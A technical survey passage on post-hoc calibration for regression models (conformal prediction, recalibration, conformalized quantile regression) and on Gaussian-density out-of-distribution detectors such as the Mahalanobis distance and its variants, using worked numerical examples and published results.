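Suppose a firm makes half its deliveries by bicycle and half by car. The model's predictions are the true means, and its errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 minute for bicycles and 3 minutes for cars. A Gaussian fitted to all the errors together has a variance of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24 minutes and its 90% interval is ±3.68 minutes. This interval covers about 99.98% of bicycle deliveries and 78% of car deliveries.

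Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming a Gaussian shape, as long as the data are exchangeable. The nonconformity score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, the threshold q comes from the sorted calibration scores as it does for classifiers, and the interval is f(x) ± q. With a large calibration set, q is about 3.84 minutes in this example, which raises overall coverage from 89% to 90%. The interval still has the same width for both vehicles, so it covers only 80% of car deliveries. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes this fixed width as a major limitation of the standard method.

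### Recalibrating a predicted distribution

Some regression models do output a distribution for each input. Its distribution function F_x(y) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct such functions with a calibration map. For each calibration case they compute

u_i = F_{x_i}(y_i),

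the predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the predictions are calibrated, 5% of these values are below 0.05, half are below 0.5, and so on. The map R(p) is the share of the u_i that are at most p, and the corrected distribution function is R(F_x(y)). For example, the predicted 95% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 95% of the time. If only 80 of 100 outcomes stayed below it, the method relabels it as the 80% quantile.

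The method requires calibration cases from the same source as the new ones, and enough of them to estimate a whole curve. Even then, it makes the frequencies right only on average, because the same R applies to every input. For example, recalibrating the Gaussian whose standard deviation is 2.24 minutes shrinks its central 50% interval from ±1.51 to ±1.08 minutes. The new interval contains half of all deliveries, but it contains 72% of the bicycle deliveries and only 28% of the car deliveries.

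The result is much better if the model outputs larger standard deviations for less predictable deliveries. Suppose it outputs 0.5 for bicycles and 1.5 for cars, each half the true value. A single map can double both, making the corrected distributions exactly right.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small public datasets. They measured calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed frequencies at several confidence levels. For a Bayesian neural network, recalibration lowered this error on all eight datasets, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on one about cars. For Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six and raised it slightly on two. They fitted the map on the training data, against their own advice, and report no significant overfitting. The same result is unlikely for a large network that has nearly memorised its training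 cases.

*Modular Conformal Calibration* (Marx, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to models that output something other than a distribution. The method needs a score that increases with the outcome y. For a single predicted number, the score can be the signed error y − f(x). For a predicted interval from l to u, it can be (y − l)/(u − l), and for a predicted Gaussian, the number of standard deviations y is above the mean. The method sorts the n calibration scores, assigns the value i/(n + 1) to the ith smallest, and interpolates between these values. The value at the score of y is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most y.

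With signed errors, the method attaches the observed distribution of errors to every prediction. With enough calibration data, the resulting distribution is right for each input if the noise has the same distribution everywhere and the model predicts the true mean. Marx and colleagues prove that even without those conditions, the chance of an outcome below the predicted p-quantile differs from p by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution and no ties between scores. For 400 calibration cases the limit is 0.25 percentage points, but it applies to the average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 400, the share of outcomes below the predicted median typically differs from 50% by about 2.5 points.

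Marx and colleagues compared small neural networks with eight kinds of output on 17 tabular datasets. After recalibration, all eight kinds were well calibrated, each with an average calibration error below 0.007, but networks with richer outputs gave narrower intervals. The average width of the 95% intervals was 1.93 for networks that output a single number, 1.85 for those that output a Gaussian and 1.63 for those that output ten quantiles.

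### Widths that follow the noise

A method can give cars wider intervals than bicycles only if it estimates the noise for each input. One way is to train a second model, σ̂(x), to predict the size of the first model's errors. The conformal score is then |y − f(x)|/σ̂(x), and the interval is f(x) ± qσ̂(x). Overall coverage holds as long as σ̂ is fitted to data outside the calibration set. Romano and colleagues point out that people usually fit it to the training errors, which tend to be smaller than the errors on new data. With a finished model, one could fit σ̂ to some of the held-out cases and use the rest to set the threshold q.

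Conformalized quantile regression, by Romano and colleagues, estimates the ends of the interval directly. It trains one model for the 5% quantile and another for the 95% quantile, using the pinball loss. For the 95% quantile, this loss multiplies the error by 0.95 when the outcome is above the estimate and by 0.05 when it is below. Raising the estimate slightly therefore reduces the loss for outcomes above it and increases the loss for outcomes below it, at rates of 0.95 and 0.05 per unit. Weighted by the probability of each case, these changes cancel when 5% of outcomes are above the estimate, which is where the expected loss is lowest.

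Quantile models trained on finite data can be wrong, so the method corrects them with a calibration set. If l(x) and u(x) are the predicted quantiles, the score is

max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, or a negative number if the outcome is inside. The method computes the threshold q from the sorted scores and returns the interval from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and they shrink. If the data are exchangeable, overall coverage is guaranteed regardless of the quality of the quantile models.

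The correction adds the same amount everywhere, so it can't fully repair errors that are proportional to the noise. The table shows the results for the delivery example if both quantile models give intervals 20% too narrow, at ±1.32 minutes for bicycles and ±3.95 for cars. All four rows have 90% coverage overall.

| Interval | Bicycle | Car | Bicycle coverage | Car coverage | Average half-width |
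|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-residual conformal | ±3.84 | ±3.84 | 99.99% | 80% | 3.84 |
| Conformalized quantiles, 20% too narrow at first | ±1.85 | ±4.48 | 93.5% | 86.5% | 3.16 |
| True quantiles | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% | 3.29 |
| Shortest on average | ±2.04 | ±4.22 | 96% | 84% | 3.13 |

The last row gives the smallest average width that any pair of intervals can have with 90% overall coverage. These intervals are narrower on average than those from the true quantiles because they cover fewer car deliveries, where each extra percentage point of coverage takes more width. Intervals can therefore be short even when coverage is uneven.

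Romano and colleagues measured only overall coverage and average interval length. On 11 datasets with a 90% target, absolute-residual intervals around neural networks averaged 2.16 in length. Scaling the residuals by a second model reduced this to 1.81, and conformalized quantile regression reduced it to 1.40. Overall coverage was about 90% for all three. Without the conformal correction, the same quantile networks covered 88.5%. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gave tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal prediction and quantile regression.

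Conformalized quantile regression replaces the squared-error model, but rectified conformal prediction, described in Dheur's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, can keep it. This method estimates a high quantile of the conformal scores for each input and uses it to adjust them, for instance by dividing each score by its estimated quantile. If the estimated 90% quantiles of the absolute error were 20% too low for both vehicles, the threshold on the adjusted scores would be about 1.25, which would restore the correct widths of ±1.64 and ±4.93. Overall coverage holds even if the estimates are poor, but similar coverage across inputs depends on estimating the quantiles' relative sizes well.

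### Calibrating the prediction and its interval together

A model can also be wrong about the mean. Self-calibrating conformal prediction, from van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, corrects the point predictions while constructing the intervals. It aims for predictions that equal the average outcome among cases with the same prediction, and for intervals with 90% coverage among those cases. It extends the Venn-Abers method from two classes to numerical outcomes:

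1. Choose a candidate outcome y for the new input, and add the input to the calibration set with that outcome.
2. Use isotonic regression to correct the model's predictions. Cases on the same step get the same corrected prediction.
3. Take the absolute errors of the corrected predictions on the new case's step, including the new case's own, and find their 90% quantile.
4. Keep y if the new case's error is no larger than that quantile.

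Repeating this for every candidate gives an interval of the outcomes kept and a range of corrected predictions. When the candidate is the true outcome, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so it is equally likely to be any of the cases on its step. The corrected prediction is calibrated because each step is the average of its outcomes. At least 90% of the errors on the step are no larger than their 90% quantile, so the true outcome has at least a 90% chance of staying in the interval.

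The user can't tell which prediction in the range is calibrated, because nobody knows the true outcome in advance. The range narrows as the calibration set grows. Trying every number is impossible, so van der Laan and Alaa use a grid. With 200 values each for predictions and outcomes, the computation took minutes on datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 cases.

This helps with unequal noise only to the extent that the noise varies with the prediction. If the firm uses cars for long trips and bicycles for short ones, car and bicycle deliveries fall on different steps and get intervals of different widths. If both vehicles make trips of the same predicted length, their deliveries share the same steps, and the interval is again about ±3.84 for both.

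The main test used survey data on how much medical care 15,656 people had used, with the outcome on a logarithmic scale. One model predicted the raw outcome, and van der Laan and Alaa took logarithms of its predictions. These logarithms were too high, by 0.69 on average for non-white people and 0.51 for white people, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. A second model predicted the logarithms directly and was fairly well calibrated. Each cell of the table gives the figure for non-white people first, then for white people.

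| Method, 90% target | Coverage, first model | Width, first model | Coverage, second model | Width, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residuals | 93.3%, 86.5% | 3.40, 3.40 | 91.8%, 86.2% | 2.82, 2.82 |
| Separate thresholds in ten bins of predictions | 91.3%, 88.6% | 3.21, 3.54 | 89.3%, 89.6% | 2.22, 2.87 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.8%, 88.1% | 2.25, 2.68 | 90.8%, 88.4% | 2.28, 2.71 |
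| Self-calibrating | 90.2%, 91.1% | 2.20, 2.91 | 90.9%, 92.4% | 2.14, 2.86 |

Correcting the predictions helped a lot with the first model, where the absolute-residual and binned intervals had to be wide enough to make up for a bias of more than half a unit. With the second model, ten simple bins did nearly as well. Conformalized quantile regression had the narrowest intervals for white people, but covered about 88% of them. The test set contained roughly 1,200 white people, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so this shortfall may be due to chance. The method's quantile models received only the base model's prediction as input, and might have followed the noise more closely with all 139 variables.

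### Recalibration as conformal prediction

Dheur proves that one version of recalibrating distribution functions is conformal prediction applied at every level, with F_x(y) as the conformal score. For level p, the threshold is the kth smallest u_i, where k is (n + 1)p rounded up, and the interval contains every y for which F_x(y) is at or below the threshold.

Here the calibration map R(p) is the number of u_i at or below p, divided by n + 1 instead of n. The corrected p-quantile is the smallest y for which R(F_x(y)) reaches p. This happens exactly when F_x(y) reaches the kth smallest u_i, so the corrected quantile is the upper end of the conformal interval. The rank argument gives it the same coverage, k/(n + 1). Dividing by n or smoothing the map breaks the exact match, though the difference is small with many calibration cases. The same limits on conditional coverage apply.

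Marx and colleagues had already proved a related result in the other direction, that a conformal interval built from a suitable score has almost exactly its target probability under some recalibrated distribution. In their experiments, the central intervals of recalibrated distributions were only slightly wider than conformal ones, so someone who needs a full distribution can get usable intervals from that distribution without running a second procedure.

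Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, first published the comparison of methods in Dheur's thesis. It covers 57 tabular datasets and three kinds of network, two that output mixtures of three Gaussians and one that outputs 64 quantiles. Post-hoc methods achieved significantly better calibration than methods that add a calibration penalty to the training loss, as one would expect, since post-hoc methods directly fit the frequencies used to measure calibration.

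The thesis contradicts itself on how often the uncorrected networks were miscalibrated. It reports a p-value of zero for most of the 57 datasets, which means rejection at the stated threshold, but it also reports that the test rejected calibration for only 11.

For the Gaussian mixtures, post-hoc methods gave better calibration than penalised training but a worse continuous ranked probability score. This proper score is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z", integrated over all z. The post-hoc methods may have scored worse partly because they reserved 15% of the data for calibration. The other methods trained on that data too, which gave them 23% more training data. The selection rule also prevented the penalised models from losing much on this score. For the quantile networks, conformalized quantile regression did better than the penalties on both calibration and the proper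 score.

Building the calibration map by joining the sorted u_i with straight lines made the log loss significantly worse, probably because the density then depends on the gaps between neighbouring values. Two values that happen to be close create a spike, and a wide gap creates a stretch of low density. Dheur's smooth map, which replaces each step with a gradual rise, avoided most of this increase. Dheur also builds the smooth map into training and reports a better log loss with calibration maintained, but that requires retraining the model.

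For outcomes with several components, such as a delivery's time and cost, Dheur proposes latent recalibration. It applies to models that turn a vector of random noise into an outcome through an invertible function of the noise and the input. Running the function backwards on a calibration outcome recovers its noise vector. If these vectors tend to be longer than the assumed noise distribution implies, the predicted distribution is too narrow, and the method corrects their lengths. Because the function is invertible, the method gives an explicit joint density for the components. A squared-error model has no such function, so its owner would first have to train one.

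## Fitting Gaussian densities to a network's features

A density fitted to a network's features describes inputs rather than possible answers. People use it to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Suppose a classifier of dog breeds gives a photograph of a teapot a probability of 0.9 for "poodle". A calibration map treats this like any other prediction of 0.9, but the teapot's features may lie far from those of every breed. To detect this, the Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each class.

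### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector for classifiers that have finished training. It needs one pass over the N training cases to collect their feature vectors z, and then takes four steps:

1. Average the feature vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
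2. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix S from all N differences.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean, D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c), and keep the smallest.
4. Reject the input as unfamiliar if this smallest distance is above a threshold.

The matrix S⁻¹ makes distances relative to the usual variation within a class. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An input 2 units from a class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16.

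The detector assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share a covariance matrix. If both assumptions hold, D_c is −2 times the log density of class c, plus a constant that is the same for every class. An input whose smallest distance is large then has features that are rare in every class.

The idea came from the softmax classifier, whose log-odds between any two classes are linear in the features z. Gaussian classes with equal covariances also give linear log-odds, as with the Gaussian logits discussed earlier, so Lee and colleagues suggested that the classifier's features might be Gaussian. But linear log-odds don't imply Gaussian features, since non-Gaussian distributions can give them as well.

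They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This is evidence that the means and shared covariance separate the classes well. It is weak evidence that the tails are Gaussian, because accuracy depends on the regions between classes rather than the regions far outside them, which matter for detection.

The first results were good, but they depended on additions to the Mahalanobis distance. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector rejected 54.5% of photographs of house numbers using the distance alone. A detector using the largest softmax probability rejected 32.5%, and ODIN, an earlier method that rescales the logits and perturbs the image, rejected 86.6%. The Mahalanobis detector reached 96.4% only after Lee and colleagues also shifted each image's pixels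 slightly to reduce its distance and combined distances from several layers. Most later work leaves out these additions and uses only the features just before the logits.

### What a wrong density costs

A wrong density does not necessarily cause more false alarms. Suppose the user computes the smallest distance for each of 999 held-out familiar inputs and sets the threshold at the 950th smallest of these values. If a new familiar input is exchangeable with the held-out ones, it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the true distribution of the features. The rank argument that proves conformal coverage also proves this.

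A threshold computed from the Gaussian itself would lack this protection. Under the Gaussian model with 1,024 features, the squared distance to the correct class mean should exceed about 1,100 in 5% of cases. If the features have heavier tails, or covariances that differ between classes, the actual share could be quite different.

A wrong density makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Suppose there is a single Gaussian feature and two equally common classes whose means are far apart. The standard deviation is 1 in the first class and 3 in the second, so the shared variance is 5. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, the detector has to accept everything within 4.93 of either mean, which covers practically all of the first class and 90% of the second. It therefore accepts an unfamiliar input 4 units from the first mean, even though that is four of the first class's standard deviations away.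 With a separate variance for each class, the ranges would be ±1.96 and ±5.88, and the detector would reject that input while still accepting 95% of familiar ones.

The 5% is also only an average over familiar inputs. In this example, all the false alarms come from the second class.

### Testing the two assumptions

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigate why the detector works well with some image models and badly with others. Their main example was SwinV2, a transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. They compared it with a vision transformer (ViT) that was trained with a carefully tuned mixture of image augmentation and regularisation and reaches 84.5%. The unfamiliar images came from NINCO, whose creators checked it for objects from ImageNet's classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the NINCO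 images with SwinV2, the more accurate classifier, and 31.3% with the ViT.

They first looked at the lengths of the feature vectors, which hardly vary in a high-dimensional Gaussian. The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector with 1,024 components is a sum of 1,024 independent terms that average 1, so the length is close to √1,024 = 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A length of 40 is more than 11 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a length of 40 or more is below one in 10²⁵.

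Real features don't have the same variance in every direction, and a few dominant directions would allow their length to vary more. Müller and Hein accounted for this by drawing random vectors from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2's features. The lengths of these vectors varied little, while those of the real training features varied strongly, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. For the ViT, the real lengths were roughly what a Gaussian would produce.

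The second test used quantile plots. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the training features, picked a direction, and plotted the sorted values along it against those expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data would lie on a straight line. The features of SwinV2 and of DeiT3, another transformer, departed strongly from the line because they had far too many extreme values, while the ViT's stayed close. The published plots show only three directions per model, which is enough to show that features aren't Gaussian but not to confirm that they are in 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

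To test the shared covariance, they compared the variance within each class to the shared variance. The measure rescales the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, and then averages the squared difference between a class's variance and 1 over all directions and classes. For a class with covariance S_c and d features, the average over directions is

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)), with A = S^(−1/2)(S_c − S)S^(−1/2),

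where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the ViT. Taking square roots, a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about 51%, 49% and 22%. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so for Gaussian features sampling noise would contribute only about 0.002 to these figures.

### Dividing features by their length

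The varying lengths matter because the distance partly measures length. With SwinV2, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Müller and Hein demonstrated this by multiplying the features of only the unfamiliar images by a constant. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when the constant was 2 and accepted all of them when it was 0.5 or even 0, which turns all their features into the same vector of zeros.

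The detector can treat a vector of zeros as familiar. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between a training vector and its own class mean averages exactly 1,024, because S is computed from those same differences. A vector of zeros has none of this ordinary variation, so its squared distance is just the one from zero to the nearest class mean, which can easily be less than 1,024. If the features were Gaussian, a squared distance of 500 would be even less likely than one of 1,600, but the detector rejects only large distances and so accepts inputs that are improbably close to a class mean.

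This probably explains some failures on very simple images, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce small activations. The detector accepted more than 10% of the images for 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image with SwinV2, and for 14 of them with a ViT pretrained by CLIP, a method that matches images with captions.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector z by its length ‖z‖ and then run the usual four steps. Suppose feature vectors have a length of about 10 in one class and 20 in another, and their directions vary equally. The variance is then four times as large in the second class. After the division, the two variances are the same, and a single covariance matrix fits both classes. Short vectors also no longer get small distances automatically. Vectors of length exactly 1 can't be strictly Gaussian, but Gaussian vectors in so many dimensions already have nearly equal lengths.

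Müller and Hein tested dividing features by their length on 44 ImageNet models and five collections of unfamiliar images. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average, and fell for 41 of the 44 models. On NINCO alone it fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. SwinV2, DeiT3's base model and the CLIP-pretrained ViT each showed large gains in the table or the synthetic tests. With SwinV2 or the CLIP model, the corrected detector did not fail on any of the 17 kinds of synthetic input. The arrows in the table show the change from dividing by length.

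| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Deviation of class variances | NINCO images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, tuned augmentation | 84.5% | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% |
| Same ViT, different fine-tuning | 85.1% | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| DeiT3 | 86.7% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 52.5% → 38.8% |
| SwinV2 | 87.1% | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 87.6% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 30.3% → 22.4% |
| EVA02 | 88.7% | 0.21 → 0.14 | 31.7% → 23.8% |

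The first two rows come from the same pretrained network. Changing the learning rate and augmentation used in fine-tuning made the network slightly more accurate but more than doubled the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted. Nobody chose either recipe to make the features Gaussian, so whether the assumptions hold seems to be a side effect of training.

The table also suggests that violating the assumptions does not always make detection much worse. ConvNeXtV2 and EVA02 violate the shared-covariance assumption nearly as badly as SwinV2, yet even without the correction the detector works about as well with them as with the nearly Gaussian ViT. A better fit usually goes with better detection within a model, but it is a poor guide to differences between models, presumably because some networks separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones better. If a network gives an unfamiliar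 input the same features as a familiar one, even an accurate density cannot detect it.

Another of Müller and Hein's checks understates how well the corrected detector does. The familiar images it wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 before the correction, and Müller and Hein compare this with an ideal of all 1,000. But a random 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would come from only about 920 classes, so the correction closed about a third of the gap between the original detector and random rejection.

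### Removing the variation that carries no information

Even a correct Gaussian can give a poor detector if most features don't help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Suppose 1,000 features vary in the same way for both. Together they add about 1,000 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. If the informative features add another 50 for unfamiliar inputs, a random unfamiliar input has a larger distance than a random familiar one only about 79% of the time. This probability, called the AUROC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

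*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Images from CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures but different classes, differed from CIFAR-100 images in the 120 feature directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions the two sets looked the same, but those directions contributed much of the total distance.

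Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance:

D_c(z) − D₀(z),

where D₀ comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same and their contributions cancel. Up to constants, the result is −2 times the log of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one class explains the features than the training data as a whole.

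Using the relative distance instead of the plain distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% on CIFAR-10 images and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a test with bacterial DNA sequences. On the DNA test, the plain distance got worse as the classifier improved. Its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training, when the classifier's test accuracy was 82.2%, to 53.1% by the time accuracy reached 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the classifier.

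Ren and colleagues also replaced the Gaussians with a normalising flow, a network that can learn densities of many shapes. On CIFAR-10 images, the flow reached an AUROC of 76.1% with its plain density and 78.3% with its likelihood ratio. It was slightly better than the plain Gaussian but worse than the Gaussian ratio. In this test, cancelling the shared variation helped more than getting the shape of the density right, although a larger flow might have done better than their single-layer one.

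The subtraction helps less with models pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on the familiar classes. For a fine-tuned ViT on the same CIFAR task, the relative distance had a lower AUROC than the plain distance (93.1% versus 94.4%). Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features.

In Müller and Hein's tests, the relative distance was only slightly better than the plain one, accepting 41.8% of unfamiliar images instead of 42.5%. The difference was larger on NINCO, where the unfamiliar images are harder to recognise: 49.2% against 53.8%. Dividing the features by their length gave a larger improvement on both measures, and adding the relative distance to this brought no further improvement. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead, and reports that this improves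 both distances on unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones.

### Using neighbours instead of a Gaussian

The local outlier factor (LOF) assumes no particular shape for the data's distribution. It estimates the density at a point as the inverse of the average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the training data, with a small adjustment for very close ones. It then divides the average density at an input's neighbours by the density at the input. A value near 1 means that the input is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 suggests an outlier.

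*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) compared the Mahalanobis distance with LOF on simulated data containing two familiar classes, with 1,000 training points each, and a third, unfamiliar cluster. With 1,000 features, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing, while LOF stayed above 80%.

All three clusters were Gaussian with the same covariance, so the detector failed even though both of its assumptions were true. It probably failed because 2,000 training points were too few to accurately estimate a covariance matrix for 1,000 features, which has 500,500 separate entries. LOF used ordinary distances, which need no covariance matrix and happened to suit data with equal variance in every direction. The simulation is a reason for caution with small training sets, but it doesn't explain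 the problems on ImageNet, where the shared matrix is estimated from more than a million images.

With real networks, the differences were smaller. Szyc and colleagues took Lee and colleagues' full method, which uses several layers, and replaced its distance with LOF. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images rose from 90.5% to 92.4%. A version that used a separate LOF for each class and compared only the directions of the features reached 93.2%. On most of the easier tests, both methods scored above 99%.

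Müller and Hein tested a simpler method on ImageNet that divides each feature vector by its length, then measures the distance to the nearest training examples. It did worse than both versions of the Mahalanobis distance, accepting 48.9% of unfamiliar images over the 44 models, compared with 42.5% for the plain version and 34.9% for the corrected one. One possible reason is that this method weighs all directions equally, while the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the variance in each.

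### Using the distances to every class

The detectors so far keep only the smallest class distance. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the others. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances have a high variance across classes. An unfamiliar image is more often at a middling distance from all of them. Their confidence score, which is high for familiar inputs, is

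−min_c D_c(z) + α · Var_c(D_c(z)),

computed after dividing the features by their length.

The theory behind it describes a network near the end of long training, when the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and the means are equally far apart. Suppose there are ten class means, and the squared distance between any two is 100. An input at one of the means has one squared distance of 0 and nine of 100, and the variance of these is 900. If an input is instead at a squared distance of 60 from every mean, the variance is 0.

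Kim and Yoon tested the score on ImageNet with three networks and five collections of unfamiliar images. On average, the plain detector accepted 62.9% of unfamiliar images, the version with length-1 features accepted 47.4%, and MahaVar accepted 44.7%. The variance alone had an AUROC of 59.9%, so it is useful only as a supplement.

The gain also depends on the number of features. Placing C means at equal distances requires at least C − 1 dimensions, but the ViT in the test had only 768 features for 1,000 classes. Its AUROC rose by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two networks. This agrees with the theory, but the test covered only three networks.

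Kim and Yoon chose α using a validation set of unfamiliar images. A user without such images, or with the wrong kind, may not get the same improvement. For the ResNet-50, raising α from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. But a variant without α did about as well on that network.

The advantage from tuning a detector can be limited to the conditions it was tuned for. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tuned a Mahalanobis detector to recognise ImageNet images with the second of several levels of artificial corruption. It beat all the other methods at that level but not at the third.

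Mucsányi and colleagues also found that the distance has almost no correlation with how much people disagree about an image's label, whereas most of the other methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46. The distance also couldn't separate the model's correct predictions on familiar images from its mistakes, so a small distance is no reason to trust a prediction. They see these results as useful, because one can pair the distance with softmax probabilities and get two largely independent signals.

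### Densities over language-model activations

Ren and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model. The familiar inputs were requests that a digital assistant could handle, and the unfamiliar ones were all other requests. With the pretrained model's features, the plain distance had an AUROC of 75.5% and the relative distance had 92.0%. After fine-tuning on the familiar requests, both were close to 98%. The kinds of request served as classes. A model that answers open questions has no such classes, so one would have to define some or fit a single Gaussian to all the data.

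*Semantic Volume* (2025), a study of newer models, measures how widely the activation vectors that represent queries or responses are spread, and interprets this spread by assuming that the vectors are Gaussian. To test the assumption, the paper uses principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to the few directions with the most variance. It then computes each vector's squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, sorts the distances, and compares them with the quantiles of a chi-squared distribution, which they should follow if the vectors are Gaussian. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement.

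R² was above 0.8 in 90.5% of cases for queries from CLAMBER, a set of ambiguous questions, and in 71.4% for responses to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The paper calls this strong support, but the test is fairly lenient. The mean and covariance are estimated from the same vectors as the distances, so the average distance is about right for data of any shape. An R² of 0.8 is also compatible with the heavy tails that caused problems in image models, and the test leaves out the directions that the reduction discarded. In any case, the paper uses the Gaussian to interpret a measure of spread, not to reject unfamiliar inputs.

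*Expected Attention* (2025) examined activations in several large language models to reduce the memory they need for long texts. It reports that the hidden states entering certain layers look roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work which found that activations within those layers look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. How well a Gaussian detector fits would therefore depend on which activations it uses.

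A bell-shaped histogram of each component is not enough to justify a Gaussian density over whole vectors. For example, if we multiply half of a set of standard Gaussian vectors with 1,024 components by 0.9 and the other half by 1.1, a histogram of any one component still looks almost perfectly Gaussian. But the vectors fall into two groups, with lengths near 29 and near 35, while a Gaussian fitted to them puts almost all its probability on lengths between 30 and 35. Müller and Hein's comparison of real and simulated lengths would reveal this mismatch, and it needs only a sample of activations.

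## What a classifier's training leaves undetermined about its inputs

A density computed from a classifier's logits or features can use only the information they contain. The classifier's training objective has no term for how common an input is, so the network may discard information needed to detect unusual inputs.

### A density read from the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, interpret a classifier's logits as a joint density of inputs and labels. If f_y(x) is the logit of class y for input x, they define

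p(x, y) = e^(f_y(x)) / Z,

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding up the classes gives a density for the input alone:

p(x) = (e^(f₁(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))) / Z.

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax, so the class probabilities stay the same. The logarithm of p(x) is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus log Z. Since Z is the same for every input, the log-sum-exp is enough to rank inputs by this density. The negative of the log-sum-exp is called the energy, so low energy means high density.

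Ordinary training does not determine the input density computed from the log-sum-exp of a classifier's logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the log loss. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but their log-sum-exp values are 2.13 and 12.13, which would give the second input about 22,000 times the density of the first. The number added can differ between inputs, so the same predictions are compatible with any ranking of the inputs by density.

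Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom and use further training to determine it. The log of p(x, y) is log p(y | x) + log p(x), and the log loss covers only the first term. To train the second, they raise the log-sum-exp on real images and lower it on artificial ones, which they generate by starting from noise and taking small random steps towards higher density. This produces a new model, so it is not a post-hoc method. The density was also mediocre at detecting unfamiliar images. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on photographs of house numbers, the density had an AUROC of 67%, compared with 89% for the same network's highest softmax probability.

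### Why it can work without that training

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) use the log-sum-exp of an ordinary classifier's logits as a score, without changing the classifier. They report an AUROC of 91% on the same house-number images, higher than Grathwohl and colleagues obtained with a score trained as a density, though the networks differed. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the log-sum-exp accepted 33.0% of unfamiliar images across six collections, compared with 51.0% for the highest softmax probability.

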